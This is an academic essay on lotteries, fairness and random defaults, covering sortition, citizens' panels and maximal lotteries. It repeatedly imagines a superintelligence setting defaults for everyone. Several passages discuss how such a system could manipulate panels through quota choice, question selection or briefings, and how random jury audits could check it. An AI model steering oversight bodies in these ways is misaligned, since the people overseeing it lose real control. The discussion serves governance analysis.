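Some philosophers doubt that a chance is worth anything to a person who loses. In *Let Them Eat Chances* (1996), David Wasserman held that lotteries can express people's equal status but have no value as a form of fairness. Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, argues that a chance is not a good of its own by comparing it to a can opener. Suppose several hungry people want one can of food. We could give everybody an opener and then allocate the can, or allocate the can and an opener together. If we hand out openers first, each person should want one. But nobody has a reason to prefer that procedure, and it would be cruel to offer the openers as consolation to those who don't get the can.

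Henning argues that people who treat a chance of rescue as an extra good are counting it twice. Suppose a rescuer can save either you or someone else, and will either toss a fair coin or save the person whose name is already on a piece of paper. If you think it 50 percent likely that the name is yours, you have no reason to prefer the coin. If you think it 52 percent likely, you should hope for the paper, since you are then more likely to live. But if the coin's chance were a good in itself, worth three percentage points of survival, you should hope for the coin, which Henning calls a "nonsense possibility".

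His argument is persuasive against the idea that losers receive a small benefit. Piller replies that Broome never needed that idea. On Piller's reading, a lottery partly satisfies fairness without partly satisfying anyone's claim to the good. The loser can therefore leave with nothing and still have been treated more fairly than if the rescuer had chosen the other person. But if the loser gets nothing from her chance, it is unclear why a 50 percent chance treats her better than any other impartial method would.

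Lazenby thinks repeated cases support the value of chances. If we hand out chances one after another, he argues, we have a reason to give the next one to somebody who hasn't had one yet, even if the person who had the first chance lost. Wasserman's view cannot explain this, because it holds that the loser of an earlier draw has not received anything. People who don't share Lazenby's intuition about such cases will find his argument less convincing.

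Another defence of equal odds appeals to impartiality, but Henning thinks a rescuer can be impartial without them. She could roll a die with 365 sides to select a day of the year, then save whichever person has the next birthday. If one person's birthday falls a week before the other's, their chances are very unequal, yet racism or favouritism can't affect the choice if the rescuer doesn't know the dates. Henning would even allow her to simply pick someone. He admits that something would be missing, because we can tell the loser of a fair lottery that she had the same chance as the winner, but after an arbitrary pick we can only tell the person who wasn't chosen that we saved the other for no particular reason.

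Another defence of lotteries is that we owe losers a reason to accept the result, and a good reason is that they could easily have won. How good this reason is depends on how the draw works as well as on the odds. Suppose a hospital gives its last bed to whichever of two patients drew the safer number in a military draft 30 years ago. Neither patient remembers his number, so the odds look even to everyone. But a different number might have kept the loser out of a war, and he would have had a different career and perhaps a different family. It is not much comfort to him that he could have won if he had lived another life. If the hospital tosses a coin today and he loses, he could have won without anything earlier in his life being different.

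The odds also have to be real. In another of Henning's examples, a rescuer tosses a coin that everyone reasonably believes is fair, and scientists later discover that it was heavily biased. The rescuer did nothing wrong, but many people would say the loser has a complaint. This is a problem for a superintelligence that can foresee how a coin will land, because the loser may think she had an even chance when the superintelligence knew she had none. Unless it used a draw it could not predict, it could not honestly tell her that she might have won.

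### Lotteries that have to run again

A draw that was fair to the people in it can be unfair overall if claims change afterwards. *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* (Le Blevennec, 2023) discusses an example by the philosopher Gerard Vong. Two sailors, A and B, fall overboard when the ship has only one buoy. The captain draws lots and B wins, but before he can throw the buoy, C and D fall in too. Vong thinks Broome's theory would exclude A, who has had his chance, and hold a new draw among B, C and D. Over both draws, A and B would each have a chance of ½ × ⅓ = 1/6, while C and D would each have ⅓ because they fell in later.

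Vong would scrap the first result and give each of the four sailors a one-in-four chance. Broome objects that this ignores B's victory. If more sailors kept falling in, B could win every draw except the last and still drown. Vong answers with a case in which B wins a defective buoy, which will save him but cause him a lot of stress. The captain then finds a good buoy, throws it to B and gives the defective one to A. It would be absurd for B to complain that he had not received the buoy he won, so Vong concludes that winning a draw gives a person no special claim to the prize. Le Blevennec replies that B doesn't complain only because he has done better than he expected. If B had won the good buoy and received the defective one, his complaint would sound reasonable.

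Le Blevennec, following a suggestion by Broome, would let B carry A's chances as well as his own into the second draw. B then has a 50 percent chance and C and D have 25 percent each. B also had a 50 percent chance of winning the first draw, so his overall chance is ½ × ½ = ¼, the same as everyone else's. If n people have already taken part and m newcomers arrive, the current winner should have a chance of n/(n + m) in the next draw. A superintelligence distributing something scarce to a growing population could use this rule to respect earlier results without favouring latecomers.

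### The case against lotteries for life-saving resources

Fumagalli wrote his article after the COVID-19 pandemic had left some hospitals with more patients than intensive care units. He argues that officials should usually give scarce life-saving resources directly to the people with the strongest claims. He thinks two patients hardly ever have exactly equal claims, and when they do, officials could just as well pick one. Lotteries can also take time and money. To weight one properly, officials have to know how far the claims differ, whereas to give the resource to the strongest claimant, they only have to know who that is.

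For the same reason, he is not persuaded by the argument that claims are often too different in kind to compare. Doctors can usually say which patient's need is greater, even when they can't say by how much. He quotes the philosopher Brad Hooker, who holds that if your claim is much stronger than mine, it is not unfair for you to get the good. Officials who hold a lottery also still have to answer for the decision to hold one.

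Defenders of lotteries reply that officials are biased and may see differences between patients that aren't there. Fumagalli suggests hiding clinically irrelevant facts, such as race and wealth, from the people who decide. Henning adds that a lottery comes too late to stop a prejudiced official, who will already have misjudged whose claims are equal.

Fumagalli is convincing about large differences, since few people would want a coin toss between a critically ill patient and a moderately ill one. He is less convincing about the 51–49 case, where he objects that Broome's side assumes, without proving it, that the weaker claimant should have a 49 percent chance. But the opposite view, that she should have no chance, is also an assumption. Still, his argument gets stronger as the decision-maker gets better at judging claims, so it applies most strongly to a superintelligence.

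### When people have claims to a default

All these theories start from a scarce good and rival claimants. Sharadin notes that Broome's account is not meant to cover claims that do not compete. But many defaults involve nothing scarce. When a university takes parking fees from pre-tax pay, no employee has less because a colleague has the same arrangement.

A random default can therefore create losers where there need not be any. Suppose 1,000 employees would each save $300 a year under the better arrangement, and the university draws lots for each of them separately at even odds. About 500 get the worse arrangement. If 60 percent of those keep it, 300 people lose $300 a year each, or $90,000 in all, and no colleague is better off as a result. The employees all have the same claim to the better arrangement, and the university could satisfy every claim in full, so nobody needs to be given a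 chance at it instead. A single draw for the whole staff would at least treat everyone alike, but half the time it would leave them all with the worse arrangement. The university also could not give the losers a good reason for their loss, since nobody else needed what they missed.

The justice argument for a lottery is no stronger when people want different things, if each person can have her own default. A superintelligence that knows what each person would want can set each default to match. If it doesn't know, it may have to guess, but its ignorance doesn't give anyone a competing claim.

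Some defaults hand out scarce goods. If a popular school has ten places left for 30 children whose parents have expressed no preference, the rule that assigns them determines who gets in. Their claims compete, so Broome's theory applies directly. If the claims are equal, each child should have a one-in-three chance.

Sometimes the people with rival claims are the ones offering the options. The top place on a ballot is scarce and indivisible, and if voters tend to favour it, the candidates have an equal claim to it. A pension provider also gains from being the default, because many customers never switch, but it is less clear whether a company has a claim to this advantage. Fumagalli notes that thinking she would benefit from a resource does not by itself give someone a claim to it. If the providers did have claims, a draw would be fair to them, but their customers might still want the better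 pension.

Other defaults have to be the same for everyone. Suppose a town closes its shops one day a week unless residents vote otherwise. Half the residents observe Friday as a holy day and half observe Sunday. Only one day can be the default at any time, so this is close to Diamond's example, with groups in place of individuals. But the town could divide the years between the two days, and Broome's rule for divisible goods would then give each group half of them.

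Henning's method, which suits this case, is to write out an alternating sequence and its reverse, then toss one coin to choose between them. He designed it for institutions that must repeatedly choose between men and women with equal claims, because it gives everyone an even chance and rules out lucky streaks. If the town tossed a coin every year instead, there would be about an 11 percent chance that one group or the other would get at least eight of the next ten years.

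The argument for a draw is stronger when taking turns is impractical. Two groups of families may want different languages of instruction at a new town's only school, and changing the language every year would disrupt the children's education. If the groups are equal in size and their claims equally strong, a coin toss gives both the same chance of something that only one can have. If one group is much larger, the town faces Taurek's problem and must decide whether to toss a coin, weight the lottery or follow the majority.

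Everyone may also have a claim not to be steered, which could apply to every default, including those for pensions and parking. The claim is not to a scarce good, because a ruler can respect it for everyone at once and nobody has to win it at a neighbour's expense. A half share of it would also make no sense. A lottery could help respect the claim, but so could any other method that kept the ruler's preferences out, and equal chances would not matter for their own sake.

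## Arbitrary rules compared with random draws

An arbitrary default, such as the first option in alphabetical order, might serve the same purpose as a lottery. Henning's view of rescuers seems to support this. He would allow a rescuer choosing between two people with equal claims to save whichever of them blinks next. He also sees nothing wrong with a rescuer who turns out to pick the person in the brightest shirt 99 times out of 100. He thinks she need not correct this habit once she knows about it, because the shirt only triggers her choice and she doesn't treat it as a reason. He makes an exception for race and sex, where a bias probably comes from objectionable attitudes.

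But an arbitrary rule that looks harmless can still group similar people together. Elster describes how Atlantic City once selected jurors by the fifth letter of their surnames. That letter has nothing to do with being a good juror, but it is m in both Wiseman and Feldman, and r in both Ferarro and Dinardo. Some panels therefore had large numbers of Jewish or Italian names. A New Jersey court held that the city's selection practices violated a defendant's right to a jury from a representative cross section of the community. A lottery can also produce a lopsided panel, but only by chance, and it doesn't tend to put the same people together again.

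An arbitrary fact can serve as a lottery when nobody involved can predict it. In an example that Elster takes from Gataker, two travellers who disagree about the way agree to follow the next bird that crosses their path. The bird's flight has causes, but neither traveller knows them, so it works as well for them as a coin toss. The method fails if someone can influence the event. Darius and his rivals agreed to give the empire to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain place, and Darius made sure his horse had been there with a mare beforehand so that it would neigh.

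Alphabetical order is easier to exploit than a random draw because everyone knows the result in advance. A pension provider that wanted to be the default could change its name to come first.

Many people also care how a procedure reaches its result, even when the odds are the same. In *On the Fairness of Random Procedures*, Eliaz and Rubinstein asked 677 students of game theory to compare two ways of firing one worker from among those who had failed an exam. The employer could check the results in random order and fire the first worker who had failed, or he could find out who had failed and then draw one of them at random. Each worker who failed has the same chance of being fired either way, and 54 percent of the students called the methods equally fair. But 40 percent thought the second method fairer, and only 6 percent preferred the first. Eliaz and Rubinstein suggest that people think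 it fair to keep everyone on an equal footing for as long as possible. A rule that ranks people by surname does badly by this standard because it separates them from the start.

### The same rule applied everywhere

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, defend arbitrary decisions up to a point. They consider several meanings of "arbitrary" and choose the one that best fits people's complaints, which is that a decision serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. For example, a hiring manager who interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces harms her own company, because she will miss good people. But a rejected candidate would have to complain that she failed in a duty to pursue her own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman don't see why she would owe him that. They allow for special cases, such as an employer who has announced criteria that applicants relied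 on.

They judge arbitrariness differently when one rule replaces the quirks of thousands of managers. Over a third of the Fortune 100 companies were using the same automated system, HireVue, to screen candidates. If such a system has a quirk, it rejects the same people at every company that uses it. Software that learns from data easily picks up quirks because it can mistake an accident in the data for a real pattern. One system seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans, but it was relying on whether a scan came from the hospital's own scanner or the portable one in the ambulance, which stamped its images with the word PORTABLE. Buying from different suppliers may not help if their systems learned from the same data.

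Creel and Hellman object to the repeated exclusion, whether or not the rule is arbitrary. A sensible rule that keeps the same people out of work everywhere also needs a justification. It has at least a weak one, because it helps the company, while an arbitrary rule has none.

Creel and Hellman recommend adding chance. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One classifier (a program that sorts applicants into suitable and unsuitable) finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all of them except Alice. The two are equally accurate, so an employer has no reason to prefer either, but if every employer uses the same one, either Juan or Alice never gets an interview. Creel and Hellman would keep both classifiers and draw one at random for each decision, a method that computer scientists proposed in 2017. Each successful candidate would still be selected because a classifier rated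 her as qualified.

This works only if each employer makes a new draw each time. If the employers drew one classifier and all used it from then on, Juan or Alice would lose everywhere, just as under a fixed rule. With separate draws, the chance that five employers in a row all reject Juan is 1 in 32.

When defaults hand out scarce places, an arbitrary rule can leave out the same people every time. Suppose five popular school programmes each have ten places for the same 30 children, whose parents have expressed no preference. If a superintelligence fills every programme in alphabetical order of surname, the last 20 children on the list miss all five. If it draws lots separately for each programme, a child misses all five with probability (2/3)⁵, or about 13 percent, so on average about four children get no place. Using an alphabetical list once might be no worse than a draw, but a superintelligence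 that set all the defaults would use its rule many times, and the families at the end of the alphabet would have nobody else to apply to.

### Thresholds and weighted chances

Alphabetical order is an extreme case of an arbitrary rule. Institutions more often use rules that have a purpose but are arbitrary in their details, and the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh thinks lotteries can be fairer than these too. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* (Vredenburgh, 2025) examines decision thresholds, which turn a score into a yes or no. A lender might require a credit score of 620, although an applicant with 619 is about as likely to repay as one with 621. Vredenburgh starts from Broome's theory that chances should be proportional to claims, and argues that any threshold is unfair unless everyone above it has an equally strong claim and everyone below it has none.

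Vredenburgh's opponents, including Brad Hooker, think that the strongest claim should win. She finds this judgement most convincing when the decision is made only once. She asks us to imagine a patient with moderate kidney disease in a country where kidneys are scarce and every hospital gives priority to severe cases. Someone else will always have a stronger claim, so the patient will never have a real chance of a transplant.

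The patient's complaint is stronger because the rules could have been different. A society can choose among several equally good principles of justice, and its culture and history may not narrow the choice to one. Officials can then apply the principles to particular people in several acceptable ways. Under another equally good classification of kidney disease, the same patient's disease might have counted as severe. Vredenburgh concludes that it is unfair to give the patient no chance at all.

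She recommends a weighted lottery rather than equal chances for everyone, as a compromise between competing complaints. Public, stable rules create expectations, and a patient whom the rules put first could reasonably object to having the same odds as everybody else. She also thinks efficiency or welfare can outweigh fairness.

Vredenburgh also answers Henning's objection that other arbitrary methods, such as choosing the person whose name begins with the letter closest to "a", are as good as a lottery. She accepts that he may be right when claims are equal. When claims differ, people's relative chances matter. A lottery can give one person a 70 percent chance and another 30 percent, but an arbitrary rule will match people's chances to their claims only by a massive coincidence or if somebody has set it up to do so.

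This is a good answer for unequal claims, but it concedes more than it has to, because her argument about the kidney patient also applies to equal claims if the same rule is used repeatedly. Someone called Zhang never has a real chance under a rule that favours names near "a", however strong his claim is, and the rule has no purpose that could justify this to him. This unfairness matters less for defaults that people can easily change, since a person who dislikes her default can choose something else.

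### What randomizing costs

Weighted lotteries lose some of the benefit of predictive scores. *Fair by chance* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, argues that each patient's chance of getting a therapy should match the probability score an algorithm gives her, and accepts that the therapy may not go to the patients who would respond best. If a hospital can treat only one of two patients, whose chances of responding are 60 and 40 percent, treatment under this lottery succeeds 52 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if the hospital always treats the patient more likely to respond.

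Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Position*, try to keep this loss small by randomizing only where the ranking is least informative. Suppose there are 100 places for 400 people. In one version of their method, the top 50 get places outright and the next 100 enter a weighted draw for the remaining 50. In simulations with normally distributed claims, this reduced the average quality of those selected by about 2 percent. When three or more institutions each selected people this way, the share of people rejected by all of them fell by more than 20 percent.

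They also tested their methods on Swiss unemployment records from 2003. The task was to give scarce places in job-search and training programmes to the people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Of the people in the data who had received no help, 44 percent were out of work that long. Among the quarter of people with the highest risk predicted by a standard model, the figure was about 63 percent, so the predictions were useful but often wrong.

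Jain and colleagues then trained 11 models, each on a different half of the training data. People whom all 11 models put in the top quarter got a place. The others entered a draw for the remaining places, with chances proportional to the number of models that put them in the top quarter. With random forests, a common type of model, the draw decided 32 percent of the places, and the share of places that went to people who would be long-term unemployed fell only from 64.3 to 64.1 percent. With decision trees, which disagreed far more, the draw decided 74 percent, and the share fell from 62.9 to 61.5 percent.

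For about a third of the places in the random forest test, it made almost no difference whether the ranking or the draw decided. The threshold there was close to an arbitrary rule, but it would have favoured the same people every time. Jain and colleagues argue that when predictions are this uncertain, the apparent loss from randomizing can be an illusion. A superintelligence with much better predictions could not rely on that argument, because it would more often know who needed the help, and a draw would more often give the place to somebody else.

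They don't regard ordinary human inconsistency as a substitute for a random draw. Judges often disagree about the same case, but their prejudices still tend to harm the same groups. They also wouldn't randomize everything. A criminal court has to find out whether each defendant did what the prosecution says, regardless of how strong the case against anyone else is.

### One draw for everybody or one for each person

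Most defaults don't involve scarce places, so the number of people who end up with something they would not have chosen matters more. Suppose that, if left alone, 30 percent of people would choose A and 70 percent would choose B. Suppose also that 80 percent of people keep whatever default they get, and that their preferences are split the same way as everyone else's.

Of the 20 percent who choose for themselves, 30 percent choose A and 70 percent choose B, so 6 percent of the population choose A. The other 80 percent keep the default, so 86 percent of the population end up with A if A is everyone's default, compared with 6 percent if B is.

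For the general case, let s be the share who keep the default, c the share who would choose A, and p the probability that a person's default is A. The expected share of people who end up with A is

sp + (1 − s)c,

where the first term comes from people who keep the default and the second from people who choose. The same expression can be written as c + s(p − c). The default therefore shifts the result away from people's own choices by s times the gap between p and c.

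A person is stuck with the wrong option if she keeps the default and would have chosen the other one. She gets A but would have chosen B with probability p(1 − c), and she gets B but would have chosen A with probability (1 − p)c. The expected share of people who are stuck is therefore

s[p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c].

An alphabetical rule sets p at 1 or 0, depending on the names of the options, and a fair coin sets it at ½. With s at 80 percent and c at 30 percent, the results are:

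| How the default is set | End up with A | Stuck with what they would not have chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 86% | 56% |
| B for everyone | 6% | 24% |
| One coin flip per person | 46% | 40% |
| One coin flip for everybody | 86% or 6% | 56% or 24%, 40% on average |
| A 30:70 draw per person | 30% | 33.6% |

Setting each person's default with a fair coin pulls the result towards an even split, so the method is less neutral than it looks. Suppose 30 percent of people would choose A if there were no default, and 80 percent keep whatever default they get. The coin then leaves 46 percent of people with A. If 95 percent kept the default, 49 percent would end up with A. With more options, an even draw pulls each one towards an equal share. If there are four options and 80 percent of people keep the default, an option that only 1 percent would choose still ends up with about 20 percent.

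The coin flip also doesn't depend on what people want. When p is ½, the formula for the share of people stuck with the option they don't want reduces to s/2, whatever c is. Even if 99 percent of people wanted B, the coin flip would leave 40 percent of people stuck with the wrong option on average, whereas making B the default would leave fewer than 1 percent stuck.

One flip for everybody and one flip per person have the same averages, but the overall result varies much more with a single flip. In a population of a million, separate flips put the share with A within about a tenth of a percentage point of 46 percent nearly every time. With one flip for everybody, a superintelligence could not predict whether 86 or 6 percent would end up with A, so it would not control the overall result. But the flip might go badly for 56 percent of people at once. A flip for each town falls in between. If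 the towns are of equal size, the share typically differs from 46 percent by 40 points divided by the square root of the number of towns, or 4 points for 100 towns.

Like the single flip, an alphabetical rule gives everyone the same default, and if names have nothing to do with popularity, it will be wrong about as often over many defaults. But the superintelligence would know each result beforehand. A rule can also imitate separate flips, for example by giving A to people born on odd dates and B to the rest. This also puts about 46 percent in A, but the superintelligence would know who would get each default, and if it used birth dates for every default, the same people would always be grouped together.

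The 30:70 draw produces the same total as people would have chosen on their own, since 24 percent get A by default and keep it, and 6 percent choose it. About a third of the population still ends up with the wrong option. Of the whole population, 16.8 percent have A but would have chosen B, and 16.8 percent have B but would have chosen A, so the mistakes cancel out in the total. Making B the default for everyone leaves fewer people with the wrong option, but they are all people who wanted A and had no chance of getting it by default. A weighted draw gives each of them a 30 percent chance, but it leaves some of the majority with A.

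To use such weights, the superintelligence has to forecast what people would choose. If its forecast is wrong, the share with A will be wrong by s times the error, so a forecast of 45 percent instead of 30 puts 42 percent of people in A. It could estimate the figure from the people who do choose, but they may differ from those who don't. It could rely on its own predictions, but then its judgement would influence the odds. If it could predict each person's choice, it would not need a draw. Where people have no settled preference until they see the default, as in the cafeteria, there is no such figure to forecast, and the superintelligence would have to choose the weights itself.

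## Drawing people and votes by lot: sortition, random dictatorship and maximal lotteries

Sortition uses chance only to pick a group of citizens, who then decide what the default should be. A superintelligence could also ask everybody to rank the options and apply a voting rule that involves a draw. Either way, the odds of each option would come from what people want, so the superintelligence would not have to forecast or invent them.

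### Drawing a citizens' panel

Many public authorities already take advice from panels drawn by lot, usually called citizens' assemblies. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, count more than 40 organizations that run them in over 25 countries. Two Irish assemblies led to the legalization of same-sex marriage and abortion.

The simplest method gives every citizen the same chance of being drawn. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) repeats an old criticism that this draw can miss a whole demographic group. If a group makes up 5 percent of the population, a panel of 40 will include nobody from it about 13 percent of the time.

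A larger problem is that only 2 to 5 percent of people typically accept an invitation, and some groups, such as college graduates, accept more often than others. Organizers therefore invite thousands of people at random, then draw the panel from the volunteers under quotas, which might require between 19 and 21 women on a panel of 40.

Quotas make the panel representative, but they give volunteers unequal chances of serving. Suppose 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of ten, and the quotas require five of each. A graduate has a 6.25 percent chance of serving, and a non-graduate has a 25 percent chance. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that exactly equal chances are mathematically impossible when organizers have to correct a skewed pool.

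This is less unfair than it looks. If the organizers invited 1,000 graduates and 1,000 other people, both groups had the same chance of serving when the invitations went out, because graduates were four times as likely to volunteer but, once they had volunteered, a quarter as likely to be chosen. But unequal chances give people a reason to lie. A graduate who hides her degree raises her chance from about 6 percent to 24 percent. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) lists resistance to such lying, fairness and transparency among the ideals that a simple lottery would achieve.

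The software that organizers used made the inequality much worse than necessary. Flanigan and colleagues tested a program called LEGACY on data from ten real panels. LEGACY chose members one at a time and was designed to avoid people who would make the quotas impossible to meet. In nine of the ten cases, some volunteers had almost no chance of being selected. For one panel of 110 people drawn from 1,727 volunteers, the average chance was 6.4 percent and the lowest was at most 0.03 percent.

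Their own program, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance any volunteer has of being selected as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. In the same case it raised the lowest chance to 2.6 percent. It compiles a list of panels that all meet the quotas, gives each panel a probability and draws one. For an assembly in Michigan, the organizers turned this into a public lottery with 1,000 panels numbered 000 to 999. Lottery machines drew the three digits, and every volunteer could look up how many panels she was on.

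### Equal chances can still favour one side

Giving every volunteer the same chance of selection does not determine which panels are likely. Suppose six people volunteer for a panel of three, and three favour option A while three favour option B. The organizer wants each person to have a 50 percent chance of selection. He could make all 20 possible panels equally likely, and A's supporters would then have a majority half the time.

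He could also rig the draw in A's favor. With probability ¾, he draws a panel of two A supporters and one B supporter, and with probability ¼ he seats all three B supporters. Each A supporter serves with probability ¾ × ⅔ = ½, and each B supporter with probability ¾ × ⅓ + ¼ = ½. Everyone has the same chance of serving as before, but A now has a majority three times out of four. As in gerrymandering, the organizer wastes B's support by packing it into a panel that B wins three votes to none.

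The choice among such draws matters even if nobody cheats. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out that many draws give volunteers the same chances, and that programs like LEXIMIN leave the choice among them to details of the software. These programs also draw from a short list of panels, so some volunteers may nearly always, or never, serve together.

De Azevedo and Gölz would make the draw as random as possible, so that if the quotas are the only constraint, every panel that meets them should be equally likely. An organizer could do this by drawing names, discarding the panel if it broke a quota, and repeating until one passed. Because that would take far too long, De Azevedo and Gölz wrote a faster algorithm that produces the same odds. It worked on 78 of 86 real cases. Volunteers' chances are less equal than under LEXIMIN, but another version lets organizers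 fix those chances first and randomizes everything else.

Their method leaves the organizers no discretion once they have set the quotas, but the quotas still need a justification. A panel on religious teaching in schools could look different if its organizers balanced it by religion rather than only by age and sex. Quotas on single traits can also miss combinations of them. As *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) explains, a panel with the right numbers of women and of young people may still have too few young women. A superintelligence could run a fair draw and still influence the result by choosing which traits to balance.

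### Lawmakers chosen by lot

Most citizens' assemblies only advise, but the philosopher Alexander Guerrero would replace elected legislatures with bodies drawn by lot, each responsible for one subject, such as health care or trade. Guerrero (2021), in *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures*, points out that modern policy is complicated and voters have little reason to study it. Their ignorance makes it hard to supervise politicians, who become easy targets for interest groups. Greene (2026), in *Lottocracy*, reviews a version with 20 such legislatures of 450 members each.

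Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, identify two claims behind most proposals of this kind. One is that choosing members by lot treats citizens more equally than electing them, since election candidates need money or fame to get noticed. Nearly half the members of the US Congress have a net worth of over a million dollars. The other is that members drawn by lot owe nothing to donors, so they should be harder to capture. Scott, in *Ensuring Fair Value*, adds that a group that always loses elections may never hold office, whereas a lottery gives it seats roughly in proportion to its numbers.

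Landa and Pevnick accept that the draw may be fair but doubt that the whole system would be. Wealthy groups could still influence the panel by spending money to shape public opinion, because the panel's views would come from the public's. They could also reward members afterwards with well-paid jobs. Elected politicians who want another term have to worry about how voters would react to such deals, but people drawn by lot know that they will leave office whatever they do. Severe penalties might deter misconduct, but they would also discourage cautious people from serving, which would make the panel less representative.

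Landa and Pevnick also expect members to depend heavily on civil servants. Newcomers who serve short terms know little about existing laws, and officials who dislike a policy can delay it until the members leave. Longer terms would give members time to learn, but would also make them more valuable to interest groups.

Greene worries instead that rule by lot gives organized opposition no way to change who governs, whereas under elections a mass movement can found a party or vote out a government. Guerrero replies that a citizen's lifetime chance of serving, which he puts at roughly 12 percent, matters more than the tiny chance that her vote decides an election. Greene answers that people often vote to register discontent as well as to influence policy.

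The 12 percent must include many bodies besides the national ones. Boston Review's *Lottocracy* reports that the federal part of Guerrero's plan would draw only 3,000 new members a year. If a superintelligence drew that many people a year from six billion adults to set defaults for the whole world, someone eligible for 60 years would have about a 1 in 33,000 chance of serving. Local panels would give people a much better chance of serving and would let different places have different defaults.

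### What a panel could decide about defaults

Besides choosing the winning option, a panel could decide which questions everyone must answer for themselves, which options are acceptable, and how easy it should be to switch. It could also decide whether everyone gets the same default or the superintelligence tailors one to each person. If the panel wanted a random default, it could write the list of options and set the odds, which would remove two of the main ways the superintelligence could influence the draw.

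One panel could not settle thousands of defaults individually, but it could set general principles, such as that medical data must default to the most private option, and let the superintelligence apply them. Other panels could then check the results. Bagg (2022), in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, proposes citizen juries that review officials' decisions and can overturn them or send them for further review. He expects the threat of review to do more good than the reviews themselves.

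Random checks could work in the same way for defaults. Suppose the superintelligence had set 200 defaults for its own purposes, and each had a 2 percent chance of going before a jury. The chance that all 200 would escape review is less than 2 percent. This would help only if jurors recognized bad defaults and the superintelligence could not predict which defaults they would examine.

Landa and Pevnick's point about civil servants applies much more strongly to a superintelligence. One that briefed the panel and carried out its decisions would have the advantages of a permanent bureaucracy and would know far more than any civil servant. Longer terms would not let members catch up. They could call outside experts, but if the experts also relied on the superintelligence, the panel would have no independent source of advice.

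Panel members also differ from the people whom defaults affect most, those who never get round to choosing. Panel members answered a letter and agreed to give up their time, which such people would seldom do. Quotas can balance a panel by age, sex and education, but organizers cannot easily set a quota for people who ignore their post. A panel might therefore underestimate how many people will keep a bad default, and accept it because anyone can switch.

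A panel can be representative and still lack everyone else's permission. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines an AI called Landru that writes better laws than any legislature and responds faster to public opinion. He argues that if good policy and responsiveness were all that mattered, the case for legislatures drawn by lot would be an even stronger case for Landru. He thinks both lack the public's authorization. Similarly, an assistant who orders new furniture without being asked wrongs her employer, even if he would have asked her to do it.

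Slater's remedy is to let the community approve the decision, perhaps by a vote, after an explanation people can understand. A panel could draft a set of defaults and the public could accept or reject it. This would give the defaults an authority that neither a panel nor a superintelligence has alone. But many people who never choose would probably not vote either, and the superintelligence would still have to decide what happens if the public rejects the draft.

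### From a panel to a single ballot

The smaller a panel is, the more chance affects its decision. Suppose 55 percent of the population prefer A to B, and panel members vote for whatever they already prefer. A panel of 1,001 people drawn uniformly at random from the population would pick B less than once in a thousand draws. A panel of 101 would pick B about 16 percent of the time, and a panel of one would pick it 45 percent of the time.

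Large panels are therefore more representative, but they are also easier to predict. A superintelligence with good opinion polls would know how the panel of 1,001 would probably vote before drawing any names. Discussion might change members' minds, but a superintelligence might foresee that too. If it also chose the panel's questions, it could refer only those whose answers it expected to like.

A panel of one is harder to predict. If its member simply names her favourite option, the procedure is a random dictatorship, a voting rule that adopts the first choice of one randomly drawn voter. The result can be extreme, because a view that 1 percent of people hold wins 1 percent of the time. But the rule has a property that ordinary voting rules lack.

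A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever do better by misreporting her preferences. Random dictatorship is strategyproof because a voter's ballot affects the outcome only if it is drawn, and then she gets whatever she put first, so she should put her real favourite first.

A rule is ex post efficient if it never picks an option when everybody prefers some other option. Random dictatorship is ex post efficient too, because it always picks somebody's first choice, and that person prefers no other option.

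In 1977 the philosopher Allan Gibbard described all the strategyproof rules that use chance. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, credit Hugo Sonnenschein with a consequence of Gibbard's theorem. When there are three or more options and voters may rank them in any order, random dictatorships are the only rules that are both strategyproof and ex post efficient. Voters need not have equal chances of being chosen as dictator, but those chances must not depend on how anyone votes.

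For defaults, the draw could pick one person to set the default for everybody, or a new person for each recipient. A new draw for each recipient makes defaults match the population's first choices in proportion, which gives the 30:70 odds from the earlier example without a forecast. It also has the same drawback, since more people are left with the wrong option than if the majority's choice were everyone's default.

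### Maximal lotteries

Random dictatorship looks only at first choices, so it can give a good chance to an option that most voters put last. A maximal lottery uses every pairwise comparison. For each pair of options x and y, let M(x, y) be the share of voters who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. If p and q are two lotteries over the options, the expected margin of p over q is

Σ p(x) q(y) M(x, y),

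where the sum runs over all pairs. A lottery p is maximal if this number is at least zero for every possible q, which means that no other lottery beats it on average.

The definition makes a maximal lottery the best way to randomize in a two-player game. Each player secretly names an option, and the player whose option has fewer supporters in a direct vote pays the other the margin. The game is zero-sum, and both players face the same rules. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that a maximal lottery exists, and there is almost always only one.

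Consider an electorate that divides as follows:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | A | B | C |
| 25% | B | C | A |
| 15% | C | A | B |
| 15% | C | B | A |

A beats B by 60 percent to 40, a margin of 20 points. B beats C by 70 to 30, a margin of 40. But C beats A by 55 to 45, a margin of 10. The majorities form a cycle, so whichever option wins, most voters prefer one of the others.

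Random dictatorship reads the odds off the first choices and gives A 45 percent, B 25 percent and C 30 percent. For the maximal lottery, let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three options. Since no option may beat the lottery, and each of the three has some chance of winning, the lottery must tie with each of them:

- Against A, it loses 20 points when it picks B and gains 10 when it picks C, so 10c = 20b.
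- Against B, it gains 20 points when it picks A and loses 40 when it picks C, so 20a = 40c.
- Against C, it loses 10 points when it picks A and gains 40 when it picks B, so 40b = 10a.

So c = 2b and a = 4b, and since the probabilities add up to 1, A gets 4/7, B gets 1/7 and C gets 2/7. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A has the highest probability because C, the only option that beats it, loses heavily to B.

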